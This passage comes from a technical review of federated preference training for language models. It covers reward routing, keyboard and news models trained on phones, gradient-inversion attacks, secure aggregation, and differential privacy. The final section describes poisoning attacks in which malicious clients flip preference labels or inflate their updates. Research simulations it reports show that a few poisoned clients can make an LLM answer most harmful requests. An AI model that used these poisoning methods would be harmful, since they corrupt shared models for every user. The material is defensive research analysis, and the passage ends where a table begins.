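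Next, the server trains its own model on public questions with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes several responses to each question, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For every response, the router picks one client, and the server sends that client the image, the question and the response. The client returns a normalized score,

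$$\bar R_k(x,y)=\frac{R_k(x,y)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on client k's training data.

Normalization matters because the router may send two responses to the same question to different clients. Suppose client A's scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and client B's have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If A gives one response 104 and B gives the other 1.5, A's response has the higher raw score. The normalized scores are 0.8 and 1.5, so B's response ranks higher. Normalization corrects for differences in scale but not in the quality of clients' data, since a response that is average for a client with excellent data gets the same score as one that is average for a client with poor data.

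The main simulation used MME-RealWorld, a public set of multiple-choice questions about images. Three clients held questions on three subjects: diagrams; books, maps and posters; and positions. The table gives accuracy on those three subjects and on all eleven subjects tested, including eight that no client had trained on.

| Method | Clients' own subjects | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 76.40% | 62.44% |
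| Average of the clients' scores | 62.70% | 61.11% |
| FedAvg on the reward models | 69.70% | 62.74% |
| MoR | 79.99% | 70.07% |
| MoR without normalization | 62.06% | 54.19% |
| MoR without router updates during GRPO | 68.35% | 62.82% |

On the clients' own subjects, MoR scored 3.6 points higher than the untrained model. Lu and colleagues emphasize its 10-point lead over FedAvg, but FedAvg and score averaging both did worse than the untrained model. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 127 to 160 questions per subject, in which case MoR's gain over the untrained model is 15 questions out of 443.

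These clients also had no conflicting tastes. Lu and colleagues turned each question into preference pairs by marking the correct option as preferred and a wrong one as rejected, so the clients differed in subject knowledge. The router only had to find the reward model that suited the subject, yet the one it picked ranked only about 70% of unseen pairs correctly. Two users who want opposite answers to the same question would be harder to serve, since nothing in the question or the response identifies the user.

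The printed formula for updating the router during GRPO also needs checking. It gives the router a reward of 1 when the training objective falls or stays the same and 0 when it rises, although the server is trying to raise the objective. The code may treat the objective as a loss, in which case the formula is correct.

In an earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, Lu and colleagues instead had each client upload its reward model and download everyone else's. A reward model with 3 billion weights takes about 6 GB at 16 bits, so each client would download up to 18 GB with three clients and more than a terabyte with 200. The server could then score responses without contacting the clients, but it would hold every client's reward model.

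In the earlier version's simulations, a language model graded answers on three kinds of tasks. When all clients used the same architecture, MoR averaged 8.58, 9.06 and 8.15, while FedAvg averaged 8.25, 9.05 and 8.08. Updating the router during GRPO also made little difference in these simulations, but it accounted for most of MoR's lead in the later version. The size of the benefit evidently depends heavily on the test.

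### The price of sending judgments

Sending scores does not always use less traffic than sending adapters. In the later version of their paper, Lu and colleagues found that, with three clients, MoR sent far less than FedAvg with full reward models but not necessarily less than averaging LoRA adapters, because images took up much of the traffic. The comparison would be different for text alone. A short question with a 300-token answer is about 1.3 KB, so scoring 100,000 responses would move about 130 MB. With a 200 KB image for each response, it would move 20 GB, about as much as the whole FedBis question-answering run.

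A more serious problem for phones is that the selected client has to be online when the server needs its score, because GRPO cannot update the model until the scores arrive. If one step needs scores from 20 phones and each has a 5% chance of dropping out, all 20 would respond only 36% of the time, so the server would need a substitute client for missing scores. POPri avoids this problem because it adds up the scores of whichever clients are available. Three hospitals with permanent servers could support MoR much more easily than a million phones.

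MoR's router also has one output for each client, so a new client needs a new output and more training. In the February version, Lu and colleagues leave clients who join later to future work. Srewa and colleagues' clients also return scores, but every country scores every output. This needs no router but multiplies the number of requests by the number of countries.

Scores are also less reusable than a trained selector. In MoR and POPri, they apply only to the texts that the clients have seen, and the server's model generates different texts as it trains. The server therefore has to collect new scores from the clients in every round, and again whenever the company wants to train a new language model on fresh responses.

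## Which parts already run on people's phones?

Google and Apple have run federated training on their customers' phones for years, so training rounds, device checks and averaging already work with millions of phones. But that training uses typed words and taps on suggestions and headlines, not choices between two answers to a question.

### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, suggests a few likely next words above the keys. Hard, Rao and colleagues trained the model that chooses these words on text stored on users' phones, using each next word in the text as a label (*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, 2018). In each round, a participating phone trained on about 400 sentences and uploaded its changed weights. Training took 3,000 rounds over four or five days and involved 1.5 million phones. Each round used at most 500 phones, so nearly all of them took part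 only once.

Hard and colleagues also trained the same network on a server, using 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets of text. On text stored on phones, the federated model's first guess was right 15.8% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the server-trained model and 12.5% for the older word-count model. In live use, the rates were 5.82% for the federated model and 5.76% for the server-trained one, and users tapped their predictions equally often. The training algorithms also differed, so federation may not explain the small gap. Still, Google could match server training without collecting the text.

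*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that runs the training rounds. A phone starts training only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as wi-fi, and stops if any of these conditions changes. It also needs a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. Because 6% to 10% of phones drop out, the server invites 30% more phones than the round needs. In 2019, the system covered about 10 million daily active phones, with up to 10,000 taking part at once.

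These rules influence whose data the model learns from. About four times as many phones were available at night as during the day. In *Applied Federated Learning*, Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) meant to train only on users in the United States and Canada, but many phones in India are set to US English by default. Those phones were charging during the North American day, so the model's loss rose each day and fell each night. The same cycle could pull a shared reward model toward one population's preferences by day and another's by night.

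Yang and colleagues' model comes closest to preference learning among Google's models. When someone types "Let's eat at Charlie's", Gboard may offer to search for the restaurant. A server-trained model proposes the search, and a small model trained on phones decides whether to show it. Each phone records whether its user clicked or ignored the suggestion, and the small model learns a score s such that σ(s) is the probability of a click. In Bradley–Terry terms, this compares the suggestion with showing nothing, which has a fixed score of zero. But users never choose between two suggestions, and they may ignore one because they didn't notice it.

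The inputs include how often the user clicked on earlier suggestions, in total and by category. One shared model can therefore adapt its output to each user, much as the PluralLLM predictor uses a group's earlier answers to adapt to that group.

Ranking is closer to choosing between answers. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of settings search on Google's Pixel phones, where a user who taps the third result has passed over the first two. Each tap can become a training label, although people also tap results just because they are at the top of the list.

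By 2023, Google had trained more than twenty Gboard language models with differential privacy, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. Each phone shrinks its model update if it is above a set size, and the server adds random noise to the sum of the updates.

| | Search suggestions, 2018 | Next word, 2018 | Next word and correction, 2023 |
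|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Suggestion clicked or ignored | Typed text | Typed text |
| Model | Logistic regression | 1.4 million weights | 2.4 to 6.4 million weights |
| Phones per round | 80 to 100 | 100 to 500 | At least 6,500 |
| What reaches the server | Each phone's update | Each phone's update | Each phone's limited update, or only the sum for two models |

Using 6,500 phones per round makes it possible to add the noise needed for the privacy guarantee without losing much accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that a run with 6,500 phones per round was about as accurate as a run with 500, even with thirteen times the noise. Phones also had to wait two to six days before taking part again, and none took part more than eight times in a run of several hundred to several thousand rounds. By contrast, the average client in the FedBis summarization test took part about 47 times.

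Such large rounds need a large population. The smallest, for European Portuguese, had about 830,000 phones, enough for only 127 rounds before some would have to take part again, and its next-word model got the weakest privacy guarantee. A preference model with similar protection would probably need hundreds of thousands of users who have made choices. The loss in quality was small. In live tests, users picked the German next-word model's predictions at a rate 8.28% higher than the older word-count model's, and the American model was within 0.4% of a neural model trained without noise.

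Google has also used federated learning to detect the phrase "Hey Google" and to suggest replies in its Messages app, according to McMahan and Thakurta's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022). Suggested replies could provide data on users' real choices between answers if the model learned from which reply the user tapped rather than from what people type.

### Larger models and secure servers

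Gboard now also has a proofreading feature that uses a large language model. Xu and Zhang (2025) write in *Synthetic and federated* that training such models on phones strains Google's federated systems, so Google tunes the proofreader on a server with synthetic data. Its Gemini model inserts typical errors into sentences that resemble phone messages, which gives pairs of faulty and correct text.

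Phones help indirectly by training small language models on what people type. Google uses these models to score the synthetic examples, and another model turns the scores into weights so that realistic examples count for more in training the proofreader. This resembles FedBis, where a small model from the phones scores the text used to train a larger model on the server. However, Google's small models score how closely a text resembles what users would type, not whether users would like it. Xu and Zhang call Google's approach an early exploration.

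In September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that Google had begun training Gboard's models in secure hardware on its servers instead of on phones. Computing gradients on phones had limited the size of the models, and training rounds were hard to schedule because enough phones had to be available at once. Each phone now uploads its encrypted training examples once, after checking that a public log lists the programs allowed to read them. Google's engineers receive only what those programs release, such as a model with noise added. The new system can also space out each phone's contributions evenly, which gives a better privacy guarantee for the same accuracy. Daly and colleagues write that Gboard's models now train faster and predict better.

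The secure hardware had until then been used mainly for analytics, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025). *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes using it to learn how people use generative AI features on their phones. Developers get aggregate findings about common uses and failures, and no model is trained on the data.

This route would suit preference pairs well, because they are small and the phone would not need the memory to train a reward model. But users would lose the guarantee that their pairs never leave the device, and would have to trust the hardware and the published programs instead.

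### Apple's tuning and device votes

Apple built its system to tune the settings that control how each phone adapts to its owner. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes its use for ranking news headlines by a reader's interests. Phones take part only if their owners have opted in, and only while idle, plugged in and on an unmetered network. Each phone stores a record of which headlines its owner tapped and which the owner saw but did not tap.

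The server sends a range of values for each setting. The phone tries random combinations on its stored headlines, measures how well each would have predicted the taps, and returns the combinations with their losses. Suppose one setting is the time it takes an article's score to halve, and the user tapped a day-old headline that started with a score of 0.8. If that time is 12 hours, the algorithm gives the tap a probability of 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. If it is 24 hours, the probability is 0.4 and the loss is 0.92. The phone reports the two times and their losses, but not the headline. The server uses millions of such results from thousands of phones to narrow the ranges for the next iteration.

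Apple tested this tuning in two runs and then in live experiments. In one run, tuning six settings lowered the prediction loss by 86%, and users opened 1.98% more articles a day. In the other, Apple tuned eleven settings and counted an article as read only if the user stayed for some seconds. The loss fell by 23%, but article views still rose by 1.87%, almost as much as in the six-setting run. Time spent in the app rose by 0.90% in the eleven-setting run and did not change significantly in the six-setting run. The two losses are hard to compare because the runs used different labels, but a larger fall in loss on the phones evidently did not guarantee a larger benefit for users.

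A tap on a headline expresses a preference, which the phone uses to rank headlines for its owner, but the server learns only a few settings that all users share. The same method could tune a personalization phase, with each phone trying several learning rates or numbers of local steps and reporting the resulting accuracy on pairs held out of training.

Apple's other example is speech recognition, where about 30 settings control how the phone uses its owner's contacts and vocabulary. On requests containing such words, the error rate fell from 24.4% to 20.1%. The signal is recorded speech, with the recognizer's confidence used in place of a correct transcript, so it involves no preferences. Apple later added federated averaging for keyboard models and for the model that detects its spoken trigger phrase. Phones add noise to those updates and encrypt them before sending them.

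In 2025, Apple described a system of device votes in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. Apple Intelligence is its set of generative AI features, and the votes help to build realistic test and training data for features such as email summaries:

1. A language model on Apple's servers writes many synthetic emails, such as an invitation to play tennis.
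2. Apple sends embeddings of these emails to a small number of phones whose owners have opted in.
3. Each phone compares them with a sample of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest.
4. The phone sends its vote with noise, so Apple learns which synthetic emails are popular overall but not how any phone voted.
5. Apple can write variations on the popular ones, such as an invitation to play soccer, and repeat the vote.

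Apple uses a related method to find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji. It queries phones about whether a certain phrase has appeared on them, and some send a random answer. In a simplified version, 10,000 phones each send the true answer half of the time and a random yes or no otherwise. If the phrase has appeared on none of them, about 2,500 still answer yes, give or take 43. If it has appeared on 300, about 2,650 answer yes, which is clearly more than chance would produce. If it has appeared on only 20, there are about 10 extra yeses, too few to detect. This is why Apple says that hundreds of people must use a phrase before it can discover it.

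Both kinds of vote show Apple what people write about and ask for, but not which answers they like. Voting for the nearest email is the scoring rule that Hou and colleagues replaced with average similarity in POPri. Apple says it does not train its foundation models on its customers' private data or interactions, and a tap on the better of two answers would seem to count as an interaction. As of April 2026, Apple's privacy notice still allowed it to collect aggregate trends from people who share device analytics.

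### What a chat assistant would have to add

None of these Google and Apple papers and posts, dated 2018 to 2026, describes an assistant that trains a reward model or preference adapter on users' phones. They are not evidence about what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or Samsung do.

An assistant would first need a source of labels. Yang and colleagues consider federated learning best for tasks whose labels come from normal use, as they do in typing. Google's logged sentences averaged 4.1 words, so a phone with 400 sentences had about 1,600 labels. A user who compares two answers once a day would need a month to produce thirty comparisons. Ratings of single answers are quicker to give, but Paulik and colleagues warn that they depend on users' goodwill and that different people may rate inconsistently. Still, a round with 6,500 phones and thirty pairs on each would cover 195,000 pairs,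 more than all of Kim and colleagues' real annotators produced together.

The phone would also have to keep the preference pairs for longer than these systems are designed to. Google and Apple advise apps to delete old training data automatically, and Apple's data store can limit the number of records. These precautions make sense for typed text, but they would stop a phone from collecting the few hundred pairs that a good personal model may need.

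Device size is a harder limit. An adapter for a 0.5-billion-weight selector has between 0.5 and 4.4 million weights, which is no more than the models that Gboard phones already exchange. But the frozen weights take up about 280 MB, compared with 1.4 MB for the next-word model that Google shipped in 2018. Training would also need more memory than the 2 GB in Google's rule, and a higher threshold would exclude cheaper phones. An independent company would also be at a disadvantage on iPhones, because Apple can schedule its own jobs on idle phones. The training app that Geyko and colleagues tested had to stay open on the screen.

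Finally, the company would have to test a model without seeing the data it learned from. Yang and colleagues used synthetic data and a few donated examples during development. After training, they checked that the model's weights made sense. That check works for logistic regression but not for a selector with half a billion weights. The company could still run the selector on public prompts and have people read the answers it prefers.

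Phones can also test the model on pairs held out of training and report the results. With five such pairs on each of 6,500 phones, the random error in measured accuracy would be only about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with more than a point in Kim and colleagues' test on 1,700 pairs. An average would hide users the model serves badly, so the phones would also need to report how accuracy varies between people.

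High accuracy on held-out pairs would not show that the language model gives better answers after training against the selector. Google and Apple test this kind of question with live experiments, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. Success is easy to measure for a keyboard, because a prediction either matches the typed word or does not. Assistants have no equally clear measure. Longer conversations could mean that the answers are more useful, or that users have to ask again. The most direct test would be to show some users one answer from each model and ask which they prefer, but such comparisons are scarce.

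## Does keeping the data on the device keep it private?

Keeping preference pairs on a phone does not by itself keep them private, because the phone sends back model changes calculated from those pairs. In most of the simulated methods, the server receives each client's update separately and can read all of it. Fan and colleagues write that this arrangement already gives a significant level of privacy, and they suggest adding differential privacy where users need a formal guarantee or protection from advanced attacks. Some of those attacks are practical, and under the right conditions a server can reconstruct the exact text a client trained on.

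### How an update can reveal its text

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and its first attention layer multiplies the embeddings by weight matrices. Let X be a matrix with one embedding per row, W the weights and Y = XW the output. The gradient for the weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y}.$$

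Every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the client's text. The server has the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, since the embeddings are part of the model, so it can test which tokens are consistent with the gradient.

Suppose each embedding has three numbers and the text has two tokens. Their embeddings are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the gradient might have the columns (0.5, 1, 2) and (−1, 2, 0). In both columns, the third number is twice the first plus the second. This also holds for both embeddings, but not for a token with the embedding (1, 1, 0), so the server can rule that token out. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a token that is not in the text almost never passes this test by chance.

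*DAGER* (2024) uses this test twice. The server first checks every token in the vocabulary against the gradient of the first attention layer to find which tokens the text contains. It then finds their order with the gradient of the second layer, whose input at each position depends on all the tokens up to that point. Starting from a possible first token, the server tries each recovered token as the next one, runs the partial text through the first block of the model, and keeps the continuations that pass the test.

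In simulations on public datasets with GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and BERT, a server recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost word for word by analyzing the gradients it received, without tampering with anything. Word-overlap scores were above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

The test works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding has dimensions. LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the texts in a batch of 128 can average at most 32 tokens. Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest selector in the simulations by Wu and colleagues, has 896, which is enough for two forum pairs of 400 tokens each. Their clients trained on batches of 32 pairs, or about 12,800 tokens, so the test would fail. A phone with few pairs and little memory would use much smaller batches and be easier to attack.

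### What LoRA and local training change

LoRA makes this attack harder, because the client sends updates only for the adapter matrices A and B. If x_t is the layer's input for token t and g_t the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the gradient for A is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = \sum_t \big(B^{\top} g_t\big)\, x_t^{\top}.$$

At rank 8, the gradient for A has eight rows, each a mixture of the embeddings. Eight mixtures are too few to identify 400 tokens, so the test works only when the text has fewer tokens than the adapter's rank. B also starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero in the first step.

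Clients in FedAvg also send the combined result of many training steps instead of one gradient. With plain gradient steps, the total change in the first layer is still a mixture of embeddings. With AdamW, which the preference studies mostly used, it is not, because AdamW scales the step for each weight separately. *DAGER* lists FedAvg and LoRA among the settings where its attack works, but a rank-8 adapter should be much harder to attack after thirty AdamW steps.

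A dishonest server can get around the limit on rank. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes a server that sends out a poisoned pretrained model and a poisoned adapter, so that the client's gradients contain its training data in a form the server can recover by direct calculation. The paper reports that the attack works on text and images, even when the text has more tokens than the adapter's rank, and needs no compute-intensive pretraining on public data. A client could get the frozen weights from an independent publisher and check them against a public checksum, but the adapter would still come from the server in every round.

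Whoever runs the server may be able to learn a user's preferences without seeing their text, because the selector or reward model that a client returns is itself a model of that user's taste. If the server sends out a weight on humor of 0 and gets back +0.5, the operator can infer that the user likes jokes. The operator can also run the returned model on other prompts, for example about politics or medicine, and see which answers it favors more than the version sent out.

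When a data-center model wrote the two replies, the server already has the texts, so only the user's choice can still be kept private. The gradient for a single pair points in opposite directions depending on which reply the user chose, so the server can calculate both directions and see which one it received. With several pairs, the gradient is a sum of known directions, each multiplied by an unknown factor whose sign shows which reply the user chose. There are far more weights than pairs, so the server can usually solve for the factors.

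### Secure aggregation

Keith Bonawitz and others published the standard protocol for secure aggregation in 2017. It lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no single update. Wu and colleagues recommend secure aggregation for FedBis, to prevent the server from inferring a client's preferences from its selector. The protocol has four steps:

1. Every client creates a private and a public key and sends the public one to the others through the server. Any two clients can then calculate a shared secret that nobody else knows, including the server.
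2. Every client splits its own secrets into shares and sends one, encrypted, to each of the other clients. A set number of shares, such as two out of three, is enough to rebuild a secret, and fewer reveal nothing.
3. Each pair of clients expands its shared secret into a random mask for every weight. One of the two adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Both send only the masked result.
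4. The server adds up what it received. The masks cancel, and the clients help to remove any that are left over because someone dropped out.

Suppose three clients have updates of 5, 3 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 share a mask of 7, clients 1 and 3 a mask of 2, and clients 2 and 3 a mask of 9.

| Client | Update | Mask 1–2 | Mask 1–3 | Mask 2–3 | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +7 | +2 | | 14 |
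| 2 | 3 | −7 | | +9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | | −2 | −9 | −7 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

In practice, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit. If the limit is 100, client 3 sends 93 instead of −7, and the total of 112 wraps around to 12. Each message is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, so a single message reveals nothing about the client's update.

Now suppose client 3 loses its connection before sending. The server has 14 + 5 = 19, but the remaining updates add up to 8. The extra 11 is the sum of the two masks that client 3's message would have canceled. Clients 1 and 2 send their shares of client 3's key. The server then rebuilds the key, recalculates the masks of 2 and 9, and subtracts them.

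The shares work like points on a line. To share the secret 6, a client picks a random slope, say 4, and gives three other clients one point each, at 1, 2 and 3, where the line's heights are 10, 14 and 18. Any two of them can work out the line and its height at 0, which is the secret, but one point alone is consistent with any secret.

Rebuilding the key creates a risk if client 3's message was only delayed. If the message then arrives, the server could add 2 and 9 to −7 and read the update of 4. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and splits it into shares in the same way. With a private mask of 6, client 3's late message is −1, and the server gets 10 instead of 4. For each client, the others release the shares of its key if it dropped out or the shares of its private mask if its message arrived, but never both.

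The protocol less than doubles the data that a client exchanges. Bonawitz et al. calculated 1.73 times the traffic of a plain upload for 1,024 clients with about a million 16-bit values each, and 1.98 times for 16,384 clients with about 17 million. Computation grows faster than traffic. With 1,000 clients and the 540,672-weight adapter for a small selector, each phone generates 999 masks, or about 540 million numbers. If 50 phones drop out, the server must recalculate 47,500 masks, or about 26 billion numbers. Phones must also stay connected for several exchanges. Later protocols reduce the work by pairing each client with only some of the others.

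Hiding single updates has another cost, since the server can no longer check them for sabotage.

### What the sum still gives away

The sum of several clients' gradients is the gradient of their pooled batch. If five clients each send the gradient of a short text, the attack in *DAGER* can work on the sum as well as on one client's gradient. The server then recovers the texts without learning who wrote them, though a text can itself identify its writer. Larger rounds help protect against this attack, since 1,000 clients with one 400-token pair each contribute 400,000 tokens, several hundred times the attack's limit for Qwen2-0.5B.

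Small rounds are also vulnerable to clients that cooperate with the server. If clients 1 and 2 reveal their updates, the server can subtract 5 and 3 from the total of 12 to get client 3's update. A server that can create fake clients can do the same without any real client's cooperation. The server can also estimate a person's update by comparing rounds. Once the model has nearly stopped changing, two sums whose participants differ by one person will differ by roughly that person's update.

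A server that breaks the protocol can more simply send clients 1 and 2 a damaged model whose gradients are always zero, so that the sum contains only client 3's update. The clients can prevent this by comparing checksums of the received models before helping to unmask the sum.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one client from the sum, whatever method they use. Under a guarantee with parameter ε, adding or removing one client changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is 2.7 for ε = 1, apart from a small failure probability. Each client shrinks its update to a maximum length, say 1, and the server or the clients add random noise to the sum. The noise reduces accuracy unless each round includes very many clients. In an adapter with 540,672 weights, an update of length 1 changes a typical weight by about 0.0014. If the noise on the sum has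 a standard deviation of 1 per weight, averaging over five clients leaves noise of 0.2, about 150 times the size of that change. Averaging over 6,500 phones, as Google does for its keyboard, leaves 0.00015, about a ninth of the change. The guarantee also limits how much a user with rare tastes can influence the shared model.

Homomorphic encryption, an alternative to masks, lets the server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it takes a lot of computation. In *SHE-LoRA* (2025), clients therefore agree on a common set of the adapter weights they consider most important and encrypt only those. A weight counts as important if removing it would raise the loss a lot, on the theory that such weights also reveal the most about the training data. This estimate of importance assumes that training has converged, which a few steps on thirty pairs would not achieve, and the server can still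 read the unencrypted weights.

### Grouping users requires facts about single users

Secure aggregation assumes that the server needs only totals. Several of the methods for users with different tastes need more than that.

In FedBiscuit, every client reports its loss on every selector, and the server uses the losses to sort clients into groups. Wu and colleagues chose losses because clients cannot share their data, but the losses can reveal a lot about that data. Suppose one selector has a weight of +2 on humor. Its loss is 0.13 on a pair where the user picked the joke and 2.13 on a pair where the user picked the plain reply. If a client reports an average loss of 0.33, its user must have picked the joke 90% of the time. In the simulations with three selectors, each client would report 12 losses over the question-answering run and 21 over the summarization run. Wu and colleagues recommend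 secure aggregation for the updates in FedBis, but the grouping step does not protect the losses.

Grouping also means that each sum combines fewer clients' updates. If only one client from a group takes part in a round, the group's sum is that client's own update. In the summarization test, five clients took part in each round. With three equal groups, a participating client has a 20% chance of being the only one from its group, and with five groups the chance is 41%.

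In FedGD, as Kim and colleagues describe it, each client tests the trial models itself and joins the group whose model has the lowest loss. The server does not need the losses, but it needs each client's group to sample the groups evenly. In the simulation, the group revealed whether a user preferred elementary or PhD-level explanations and whether they liked humor. Five clients take part in each round, so if all four groups are represented, three of them have only one client.

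FedVPA-GP reveals the most about its users. Koo and colleagues have each client send the server its adapter weights, the mean and variance of its preference vector, and its number of pairs. The server clusters the means and sends each client's mean and variance to other users' phones. In the simulation, the vectors of helpfulness clients and harmlessness clients formed separate groups, so anyone who held a vector could tell which kind of client it came from. The server also trains a language model that takes the vector as input, so it can generate the answers that a particular user is supposed to like. Clients do not exchange raw data, as Koo and colleagues emphasize, but the vector summarizes the user's taste, and their algorithms send it without masks or added noise.

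### Which methods could run on sums alone

None of these three papers shows how its grouping step could run under secure aggregation. The assessments in the table are inferred from what each published algorithm sends, not from tests.

| Method | What the server needs | Compatible with secure aggregation as published? |
|---|---|---|
| FedBis, FedDPO | A weighted sum of updates | Yes |
| pFedDPO, FedRLHF | A plain sum of updates | Yes |
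| POPri | The total score of each text | Yes, and its design includes it |
| APPA | Each group's score for each answer | No, but it could be rewritten |
| Mixture-of-Rewards | A sum for the router, then one client's score for each response | Only for training the router |
| FedBiscuit | Each client's losses and a sum for each group | Only for training, with much larger rounds |
| FedGD | Each client's group and a sum for each group | Only for training, with much larger rounds |
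| FedVPA-GP | A sum of updates and each client's vector | Only for the updates |

Masking also works with weighted averages. Each client multiplies its update by its number of preference pairs, then masks and sends both the product and the number of pairs. The server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of pairs.

APPA could also work with totals, because its weights depend on each group's own record and a sum over all groups, and its reward is the logarithm of another sum. The groups would need to calculate their own terms in two passes. A rule that uses only the worst-served group's score cannot work with totals, because a minimum is not a sum. Mixture-of-Rewards cannot either, because it gets each score from one particular client.

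### Grouping without identifying anyone

Clients could train group models without telling the server which group they belong to. With three selectors, each client would upload three updates, with its real one for its own group and zeros for the other two. Secure aggregation over the whole round would give the server one sum per selector and the number of real updates in it. Clients would also have to download all three selectors, since asking for only one would reveal their group. With 2.2 MB adapters, each upload would grow to 6.6 MB, not counting the masks. A sum could still contain only one client's real update, but the server would not know whose.

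This would not reproduce FedBiscuit exactly, because FedBiscuit makes the groups equal by comparing the losses of different clients, and the server would no longer have those losses.

Phones could do FedGD's even sampling themselves. The server would publish the group sizes, which it can learn as totals, and each phone would decide at random whether to join a round. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, each phone would join with a probability of 8.3% in the large groups and 25% in the small ones, so each group would supply 1.25 clients on average. The server would learn little from a user joining once. Over the 200 rounds of FedGD's second phase, however, a client from a small group would join about 50 times and one from a large group about 17 times, so the server could tell them apart. This approach therefore suits phones that take part once or twice, not a fixed set of forty clients.

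Clients could instead report their groups with random errors, but the errors would have to be rare for the sampling to work. To satisfy ε = 1 with four groups, a client reports its true group only 48% of the time. Elementary-level users make up 75% of the clients in the uneven simulation, and would still make up 73% of the sample if the server sampled evenly from the reported groups. At ε = 3, their share would fall to 60%, compared with 50% if the server knew the true groups.

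FedVPA-GP could replace the individual vectors with averages. Each client would add its vector to the total for the nearest cluster, and the server would send back the cluster averages as the prior. The server could train its language model on vectors drawn from these clusters. But a user who wants personalized answers from a model in a data center would still have to send their vector with the question.

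The server could also do the grouping in secure hardware of the kind Google now uses to train its keyboard models. A published program would read the losses, sort the clients and send each phone its group assignment in encrypted form. Users would have to trust the hardware and the program. Homomorphic encryption is less suitable because sorting requires comparing encrypted numbers, which takes much more computation than adding them.

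The simplest way to avoid the conflict is to train one shared model with FedAvg and let each phone personalize it after the rounds end. The server then needs only sums, and the steps that depend on one person's taste stay on the device. In Kim and colleagues' simulation with unequal groups, clients that started from 400 rounds of plain FedAvg were less than two points behind FedGD after ten local steps and level with it after 80.

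## What can malicious clients do, and can the server stop them?

The server cannot check preference pairs it never sees. Anyone who controls a client can give it false choices or send back an update that no real choices would produce, and FedAvg mixes the result into everyone's model. In simulations of federated instruction tuning, where clients train on written answers instead of preference pairs, two or three malicious clients out of ten were enough to make a language model answer most harmful requests. More cautious ways of averaging barely helped. A search of arXiv found no direct test of malicious clients on federated reward models or federated DPO, so the evidence for preference training is indirect.

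### False choices and altered updates

A poisoned client is one that sends updates meant to corrupt the shared model. Its owner may tap the worse reply each time and let the app train as usual. The labels are then false, but the update is about as large as an honest client's. An owner who can modify the app can instead change the update directly and make it as large as they like.

A false label pushes the model's scores hardest where the model is already right. In the sleep example, the honest choice pushes the scores with a strength of 0.31, and the false one pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.69. These strengths always add up to 1, however much the model has learned. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove that this also holds for DPO with a simple kind of policy. They also show that the number of flipped labels an attacker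 needs grows at least in proportion to how strongly the clean pairs push the model away from the attacker's goal.

A malicious client that alters its update can make it arbitrarily large. Suppose nine clients want to raise the weight on humor and send +1, while a tenth sends −19. The average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so one client has reversed the decision of the other nine. If the server caps the size of every update at 1, the −19 becomes −1 and the average is +0.8.

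The server also has to limit the number of preference pairs a client can claim, because FedAvg weights each client's update by that number. If nine clients hold 30 pairs each and a tenth claims 3,000, the tenth gets 92% of the weight. If the other nine send updates of +1 and the tenth's is capped at −1, the average is still −0.83.

Even if the server caps the length of each client's whole update, a malicious client can still have a large effect on a few weights. An update of length 1 spread evenly over 100 weights changes each of them by 0.1, but an update of the same length concentrated on one weight changes it by 1, as much as ten clients with evenly spread updates pushing it in the same direction.

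Once the server has capped sizes and counts, a client's influence depends on how many others take part. One client out of five, as in a FedBis round, contributes 20% of the average, while one phone out of the 6,500 in a Gboard round contributes 0.015%. To hold 1% of every round in Google's European Portuguese population of about 830,000 phones, an attacker would need about 8,300 of them, real or fake. Small simulations therefore overstate what one person could do to a large system, though not what the same share of clients could do.

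Differential privacy also limits attackers, because it bounds how much one client can change the probability of any given result. The bound weakens quickly when clients cooperate. At ε = 1, one client can change that probability by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7, but five clients together can change it by up to e⁵, or about 148.

### Unsafe answers from a few clients

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai et al., 2024) simulated ten clients training an adapter for Llama2-7B, each with 500 examples. Seven clients' data consisted of ordinary conversations, and the other three had harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Three randomly chosen clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The researchers then sent the model harmful requests and had another language model judge whether its answers were safe.

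*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated this setup with newer models and varied the number of poisoned clients. With Llama3.1-8B, 75.8% of answers were safe when no clients were poisoned, 20.8% when two out of ten were, and 7.7% when five were. The first two poisoned clients therefore caused about four fifths of the drop seen with five. The model's score for ordinary helpfulness did not fall, so tests of general quality alone would have missed the attack.

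The table compares defences in both studies when three of the ten clients are poisoned. It gives the percentage of answers judged safe, with the same two datasets for honest and poisoned clients.

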